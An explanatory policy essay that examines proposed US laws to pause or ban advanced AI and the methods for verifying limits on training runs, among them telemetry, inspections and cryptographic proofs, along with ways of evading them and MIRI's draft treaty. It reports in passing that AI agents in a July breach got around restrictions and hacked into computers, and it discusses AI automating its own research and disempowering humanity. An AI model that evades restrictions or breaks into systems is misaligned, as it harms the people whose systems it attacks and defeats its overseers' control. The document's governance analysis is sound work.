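Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would let companies keep training models in the data centers they already have.

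The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool its hardware with liquid. Two servers, each with eight H100s, together need about 20 kilowatts. These physical tests are easy to check from building plans and don't depend on what the owner says about its software. But they would also seem to cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather.

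A site just below 20 megawatts could hold about 14,000 H100s, enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in five and a half months. The owner would have to show that the site doesn't count as AI development "at scale", which would be hard.

Existing data centers would also become more useful over time. If better algorithms kept doubling the value of each operation every nine months, as in the research cited earlier, a data center without upgrades could do the equivalent of 16 times as much training after three years. The moratorium would slow the industry considerably, but capabilities would still improve.

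The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws on several subjects and expressly lifted it. For safety, the government would have to approve AI products before release. Congress would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the companies' wealth with the public and ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. There are reasons to want all of these, but together they could keep the moratorium in place long after someone had solved the safety problem.

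The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would meet that condition, so American allies as well as China would lose access to the chips. At least until foreign chipmakers caught up, the export ban would address the objection that companies would build abroad instead. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and refuse future permits, but the bill sets no fine for building illegally.

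### Pausing development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would impose a more direct pause. Companies would have to stop developing the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

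This pause has a clearer end than the construction moratorium, but it gives the executive branch a lot of control over its length. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department without a secretary, and one who disliked regulation could end it early by having the department issue weak rules quickly. Congress could limit both risks by setting minimum standards for the rules and a deadline, after which the pause would end unless Congress voted to extend it.

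### How the bill defines superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Three weeks later, Fortune described the first test as exceeding human ability, which would cover fewer systems than matching it.

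The bill also bans systems with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

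Under a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But inspectors have no way to measure superintelligence as they can measure uranium enrichment.

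| Measure | What it would stop | When it would end | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered company's model, after an incident | No fixed date; on reconsideration or in court | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Data center moratorium | Construction and upgrades | When new laws expressly lift it | No fine; possible refusal of permits |
| Ban Act's pause | Development of the most advanced AI | When a new department has rules in place | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution |
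| Ban Act's prohibition | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Permanent | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution |

### Could a developer know in advance?

Unlike a compute threshold, a test based on abilities doesn't let a developer know for certain in advance whether a model will qualify. A developer could start a training run in good faith and find three months later that the model was skilled at hacking. By then it would already have developed the system and would possess it. The words "easily be modified" add to the uncertainty, because a model might qualify only after an outsider found a better way to use it.

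According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who was surprised by a model's abilities might have a defense, but one who trained a larger version of a model that was already close to the legal threshold probably would not. Careful developers would have to stay well below that threshold without knowing where it was. The sponsors may not mind, since they want a wide safety margin, but a law could create one more fairly by setting a compute limit, requiring tests at agreed points during training, and protecting developers that stop and report as soon as a banned ability appears.

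Today's models may already be illegal under the bill. Reason notes that the sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. It also cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with the research. A defender of the bill could argue that helping researchers is different from automating the whole process, but that argument doesn't cover hacking, and the agents in the July breach got around restrictions and broke into computers.

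The main definition is less clear because it doesn't specify which humans a model has to match. The leading models probably match an average adult on a broad range of written tasks, but matching the best expert in every field is a much higher standard. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A prosecutor could quote that statement in court as evidence that the model meets the "match" wording.

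So Reason's central objection is largely right, at least for the precursor traits. If an open-weight model has a banned trait, a university that keeps a downloaded copy for research possesses a banned system. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that owners of existing models might get a chance to comply. But an owner couldn't be sure that a capability had been removed.

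### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Act, but *Reason* found that the Act uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

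A ban might single out research that uses AI to develop AI because each improvement could help produce the next, leaving people less time to notice problems. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls this use of AI an especially consequential field to watch. A ban on this research alone could in principle leave developers free to improve AI for medicine or education.

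A ban on recursive self-improvement would be difficult to apply because AI companies already use AI throughout their research. A model might suggest a line of code, run an experiment that a person designed, or choose the experiments itself and use the results to train its successor. Most people would call only the last of these recursive self-improvement, but a company can reach it through a series of small changes rather than one decision.

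Measuring speed doesn't solve this. Suppose AI instantly does half the work of a research project and people do the other half at their usual pace. The project takes half as long, so research goes twice as fast, even though people still do a great deal of it. If AI does 80 percent of the work at ten times human speed, the overall gain is:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6 times

A legislator would have to decide whether speeding up research by a factor of 2 or 3.6 counts as "greatly" accelerating it. A regulator would then have to estimate how fast the company's research would have gone without AI, and the company could dispute any estimate.

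Requiring human approval of each change is simpler, but an engineer could comply by approving a hundred changes an hour without properly reviewing them. A rule covering one specific act would be more workable. For example, it could forbid an AI system from starting or altering a large training run until people had reviewed the plan and tested the latest version. A regulator could use the company's logs to check compliance. AI could still speed up research under this rule, but people would keep opportunities to halt the process.

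### Arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban point out that some harms can't be undone. Society usually learns how to regulate a technology from its accidents, but it could not learn from an accident that left people unable to regain control. No one has shown how to control a system that is much more capable than its overseers, and recent incidents have made companies' assurances harder to trust. Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said at some point that they would halt or pause development if a model became too capable for their safeguards. Employees of leading companies have also endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe".

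A good argument against a ban is that researchers learn to control AI partly by studying capable models, so a ban could block the work that might one day make the ban unnecessary. The Ban Act makes this problem worse because it is permanent. The Moratorium Act quotes a statement, supported by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that would lift a prohibition once there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The Ban Act has no such condition, so Congress would have to repeal or amend it even if researchers found a proven method of control.

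Opponents also point to the benefits that people would lose. If superintelligent AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But if the same year of delay reduced the chance of everyone dying by just 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million lives on average. The one-tenth and 0.1-point figures are invented, and small changes to either would reverse the result. The example mainly shows that even a small risk of extinction can outweigh very large benefits, and that the answer depends on estimates nobody can make with confidence. Supporters add that existing models and specialized tools could deliver many of the benefits. That argument is fair for a ban on superintelligence alone, but it is weak for a bill whose precursor traits cover existing models.

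The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues against a moratorium because China is not slowing down. If only the United States stopped, its companies would lose their lead and someone else might build the dangerous system. Supporters reply that being first to build something nobody can control is not a victory. The Ban Act would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop development elsewhere. According to the Moratorium Act's findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did too. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a ban is also under discussion in the United Kingdom. These points make an international agreement worth seeking, but its value would depend on whether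 countries could check each other's compliance.

Vagueness is the easiest objection to fix. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence would make judges especially careful. Supporters can answer that other laws use general terms too, and that the new department could write precise rules. Congress could limit the prison terms to violations of those rules, so that nobody would go to prison for something the rules didn't yet forbid.

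The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and some campaigners have gone to court instead. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Private plaintiffs under those laws generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. A judge who sided with them would also have to define the "most advanced" models, and the order would bind only the companies in the case.

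## Checking limits on training, within a country and between countries

A company or government could secretly break a pause on large training runs, so an authority enforcing it would need a way to find undeclared runs, possibly in a country that wanted to hide them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions.

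*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the training that developers declare and ruling out undeclared training. Undeclared training could take place in a hidden data center or alongside legitimate work in a known one.

### How many chips a large run needs

A run is easier to notice the more chips it needs. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

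operations per chip = (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.46 × 10^21

chips for 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, this cluster would draw about 41 megawatts, about as much as 34,000 American homes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips alone would cost around $900 million. It would be very hard to buy, power and cool all this without anybody noticing.

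A limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce. About 290 chips could reach it in the same 100 days. They would fit into 37 servers in one large room and use about as much power as a big supermarket.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s needed for 100 days | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Power | 0.4 megawatts | 4 megawatts | 41 megawatts |
| Cost of buying the chips | $9 million | $90 million | $900 million |
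| Cost of renting them at $2 an hour | $1.4 million | $14 million | $140 million |

A developer can use fewer chips for longer, but only up to a point. The 290 chips would need 27 years to perform 10^26 operations, and the model would be out of date by then. Newer chips make a bigger difference. About 13,000 of Nvidia's B200s could replace the 29,000 H100s, going by the ratings in the American export rules.

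### Records, bills and inventories

An authority would normally start with the developer's records, such as training code, logs and saved copies of the model, and check whether they agree with each other. Suppose a developer reports training the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP example model, but its 29,000 chips were busy for the whole 100 days. The report leaves about 6.4 × 10^25 operations unexplained. The developer may have used them to answer customers' questions or to run experiments that failed, but it would have to show which.

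Authorities can check a developer's training records today, and the EU's AI Office can already demand documents. The records contain valuable secrets about how the developer trains its models, so the authority has to protect them. Checking records doesn't help with a training run that the developer never recorded.

Cloud billing data shows how much computing power each customer rented, and it comes from a company with less reason to lie than the developer. A $140 million bill would stand out, but a $1.4 million bill might not, because plenty of businesses spend that much on computing. A developer could also divide the work among ten cloud companies, each of which would see only a tenth of it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that such a split is hard to spot unless the companies share information. Sharing it would reveal customers' spending and plans to competing cloud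 companies, so a government agency would probably have to collect the data itself. Billing data also leaves out developers that own their chips.

A chip inventory would cover those developers. Manufacturers could record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners could report later sales. This would show who could carry out a large run, but not who is doing so. Manufacturers already have sales records, but no government has a complete register, and a register of new chips would miss those already sold. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that 750,000 to 1 million restricted chips have reached China, enough for at least 25 simultaneous runs of 29,000 chips each. Governments would also hesitate to reveal how many chips their armies and intelligence agencies own.

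### Power, inspectors and employees

Power companies know which customers use 41 megawatts, and satellites can photograph a data center's construction site, power lines and cooling equipment. Governments can already do this without the other country's permission and without exposing many commercial secrets. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power on their own. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving one to users, and satellites couldn't pick out a 0.4-megawatt cluster in a city. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

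Inspectors can enter a data center, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the chip register and question the staff. But they need to know where the data center is, and a developer could change what its chips are doing after the inspectors leave. Inspectors might also learn how the site protects its model weights, which would be useful to a spy. Arms control treaties have relied on inspectors for decades, but no treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centers.

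Employees may know about a run that inspectors would never find. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

If only 10 people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. So whistleblowers, like satellites, are better at exposing large projects than small ones. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs are ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because a government can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk. A program could protect trade secrets by accepting reports only through a confidential channel and only about violations.

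### Telling training from other work

An authority may know about a data center but not what its chips are doing. Training uses about three times as much computation per token as running a model, which affects the chips' power use, temperature and memory in ways that software can learn to recognize.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, ordinary AI use and other work such as video rendering. Their software was 98.2 percent accurate at telling whether a chip was training. In the hardest tests, where someone who had studied an earlier version of the detector disguised the training, it caught 43 to 87 percent of the disguised training.

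The software also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. At that rate, an authority that checked 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms. That many would be manageable if each one led to a question, but not if each one led to an automatic shutdown.

The results also assume that nobody can fake the readings. A cloud customer usually can't, because the cloud company controls the machine. A government hiding its own training could fake them, and the hardware to prevent this doesn't exist yet. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to superintelligence development, but the paper states this limitation openly.

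An authority could use a separate sensor to avoid relying on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single H200 chip from outside, 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, they could separate training from ordinary AI use and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to their software. An authority would still have to install such sensors across a whole data center and stop the owner from interfering with them.

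The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used don't include weights or training data, so developers should find them easier to accept than inspections. But very precise sensors could reveal more. Earlier research they cite used magnetic readings from a chip's power cable to work out the structure of a neural network. A developer would reasonably want to know what else a rival government could learn from 10 million measurements a second.

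### Proving what a chip computed

The most ambitious methods would produce evidence of the computation itself. In one version, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and gives the authority a digital fingerprint of each saved copy. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it stops the developer from swapping in different ones later. The authority picks some intervals at random, and a small cluster that both sides trust repeats the training for each one, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result matches the next.

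If the developer had falsified 10 percent of the intervals and the authority checked 30, the chance of missing every false one would be:

0.9^30 ≈ 4 percent

This would show that the declared run was genuine. To rule out a second run on the same chips, the authority would compare the computing power the declared work needed with the total it estimated from power meters.

Baker and colleagues describe two other options. The chips could keep secure logs of their own activity, or devices attached to the network could intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the developer's account. Built-in logs could reveal the most, but China would have to trust chips designed in America, and owners might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough. Existing data centers could add some of the network devices. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*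 (2026) focuses on systems that rival states could quickly add to existing data centers.

These methods could protect secrets much better than inspectors reading code. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and keep weights and customer data private. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, argues similarly that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But it is much easier to prove something about one computation than about everything a data center did for three months. Engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices, and Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain easy to get around until research makes substantial progress.

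| Method | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer records | Runs left out of the records | Training methods | Yes |
| Cloud billing data | Privately owned chips; divided work | Customers' plans | Yes, but companies don't pool it |
| Chip inventory | Old and smuggled chips; how owners use them | Military and commercial capacity | Only in part |
| Power use and satellites | Small sites; the type of work | Few | Yes |
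| Inspections | Unknown sites; activity between visits | Code and security measures | Yes, but no AI treaty provides for them |
| Whistleblowers | Small, loyal teams | Whatever an employee reveals | Yes |
| Telling training from other work | Some disguised training; unmonitored chips | Few, unless sensors are very precise | In experiments |
| Proof of what a chip computed | Unmonitored chips | Few, if the system is secure | Mostly needs research |

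### Distributed training and other ways around a limit

A developer can spread its chips across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could link sites of a few hundred megawatts each and run them as one cluster. This would complicate an authority's work, but it wouldn't hide the sites, since 300 megawatts can power more than 200,000 H100s.

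Training over the internet on thousands of small machines would be a bigger problem. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. By the formula from earlier, that took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less than the American threshold of 10^26. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters. If it used about 1 trillion tokens, as the earlier internet-trained model INTELLECT-1 did, it took about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, around 230 times less than the threshold and some 3,000 times less than the estimate for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

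Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found a similar gap before Covenant-72B, with the largest internet-trained models using about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. So the title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is fair, at least for a limit of 10^26. Decentralized training may soon become a problem for a limit of 10^24, since Covenant-72B probably used almost half that amount. However, these projects recruited participants publicly, which a secret project couldn't do.

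A developer could also split the training into runs that each stay below the limit, with each run starting from the weights the previous one produced. A law can apply the limit to the total across runs, as the American laws and the EU's rules largely do. But to check that total, the authority would need to know where each run's starting weights came from.

Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between training and ordinary use. The model spends much of its time writing answers, exactly as it would for customers, and learns only from some of them. If a model writes ten answers for every one it learns from, at 2 operations per parameter for each token written and 6 for each token trained on, ordinary-looking work makes up:

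(10 × 2) ÷ (10 × 2 + 6) ≈ 77 percent of the computation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and running models as the two grow more alike. Chips that could run models but not train them would help, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that today's specialized chips aren't limited enough to prevent training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments also need rules on how much computing power a model uses after training, and those rules would need their own monitoring.

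Better algorithms may weaken any fixed limit more than anything else does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could do with about 360 chips what takes 29,000 today. The authority would have to keep lowering the limit and watch ever smaller clusters just to prevent models of the same ability.

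### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, all at MIRI, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its main decisions.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of the usual American threshold. The example model would exceed the draft's limit by a factor of 36. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only approved techniques. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models are already too widespread to recall.

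Under the draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and could destroy old ones only under supervision. The limit is low enough that a single cluster of 16 H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 18 such clusters working together could do it in about 100 days. The draft forbids linking them, but to enforce that ban the authority would have to find 18 rooms, each with two ordinary-looking servers.

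The low limits would also affect people who pose no threat. The training run for Pluralis-8B, by 330 contributors on home internet connections, exceeded the 10^22 threshold, so inspectors would have had to approve it. In practice, the treaty would probably end such projects.

The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, since these would undermine the limits. This is its most controversial part, because governments would have to stop scientists from studying and publishing certain ideas, and American courts might well object. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting chips alone would let progress continue through software. They think the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

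Critics could reasonably worry about governments tracking chips, supervising training and questioning scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That reply depends on superintelligence being possible and fairly close, so someone who doubts either would see a large increase in surveillance for little benefit.

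The November 2025 draft may also be out of date already. It focuses on training and lets people keep using existing models, but it says governments would need controls on use as well if a model could substantially automate AI research. A year later, METR estimated that AI's help with research was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. If that help continues to grow, a treaty would need more intrusive checks than the ones in the draft.

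*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something milder, a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. They could still build large models, so fewer of them would have a reason to hide.

### What governments have agreed to so far

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their treaty. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is nevertheless the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second part of their November proposal in Just Security, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their proposal is broader than MIRI's focus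 on training.

Whether restraint is rational depends partly on the chance of catching a cheat. In a simple model, cheating doesn't pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance of detection, L is what the cheater loses if caught, and G is what it gains if not. If the gain is four times the loss, p has to be above 80 percent. No single method in the table is likely to reach that level against a determined state. But if six methods each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret run and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent. Real methods are less independent than this, because a state that hides a data center well will probably choose its staff carefully too. Detection also has to come in time, since a government that learned of a 100-day run on day 120 would find the model already trained.

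The agreements that governments have signed contain no such checks. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits, so an inspector would have no standard for judging a developer. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

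Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). All 193 member states had met in Geneva that summer for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A year is very short for a treaty with inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate the START treaty on nuclear weapons, even though they already knew how to count missiles. A year might be enough to agree on principles and set up a body that could test verification methods.

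The United States and China plan to hold talks on AI safety, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls one of the most important results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Verification research would be a sensible early subject, because neither country will trust a monitoring device that only the other has examined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from China and several Western countries, discusses how the two sides could develop methods that both trust. The two governments could work on this before agreeing on any limit.

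### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

Supporters of an AI treaty often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and the comparison works fairly well for the largest training runs. Both technologies require large sites and expensive equipment from a few suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so a similar body could probably monitor the data centers that can perform 10^26 operations in a few months.

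The comparison with nuclear test bans is less encouraging for small training runs. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned tests everywhere except underground. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from those talks. A limit of 10^26 FLOP resembles the ban on atmospheric tests because countries can check much of it from a distance, while a limit of 10^24 would depend on the kind of intrusive inspection the two sides could not agree on in 1963.

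Uranium is also easier to monitor than AI chips and models. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software can't lower that amount the way it can lower the computing needed to train a model. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A chip can also switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes and leave no physical residue for an inspector to find.

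Even with these advantages, nuclear inspectors missed a secret weapons program in Iraq. The IAEA checked Iraq's declared sites for years while the program was running, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Countries then gave the agency stronger powers to look for undeclared activity. An AI agency would need such powers from the beginning, since much of the danger would come from undeclared chips.

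The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside it. An agreement to audit large models could likewise do a lot of good even if a few developers escaped it. MIRI's treaty would have to meet a much higher standard, because MIRI believes that a single superintelligence, built by anyone, could kill everybody.
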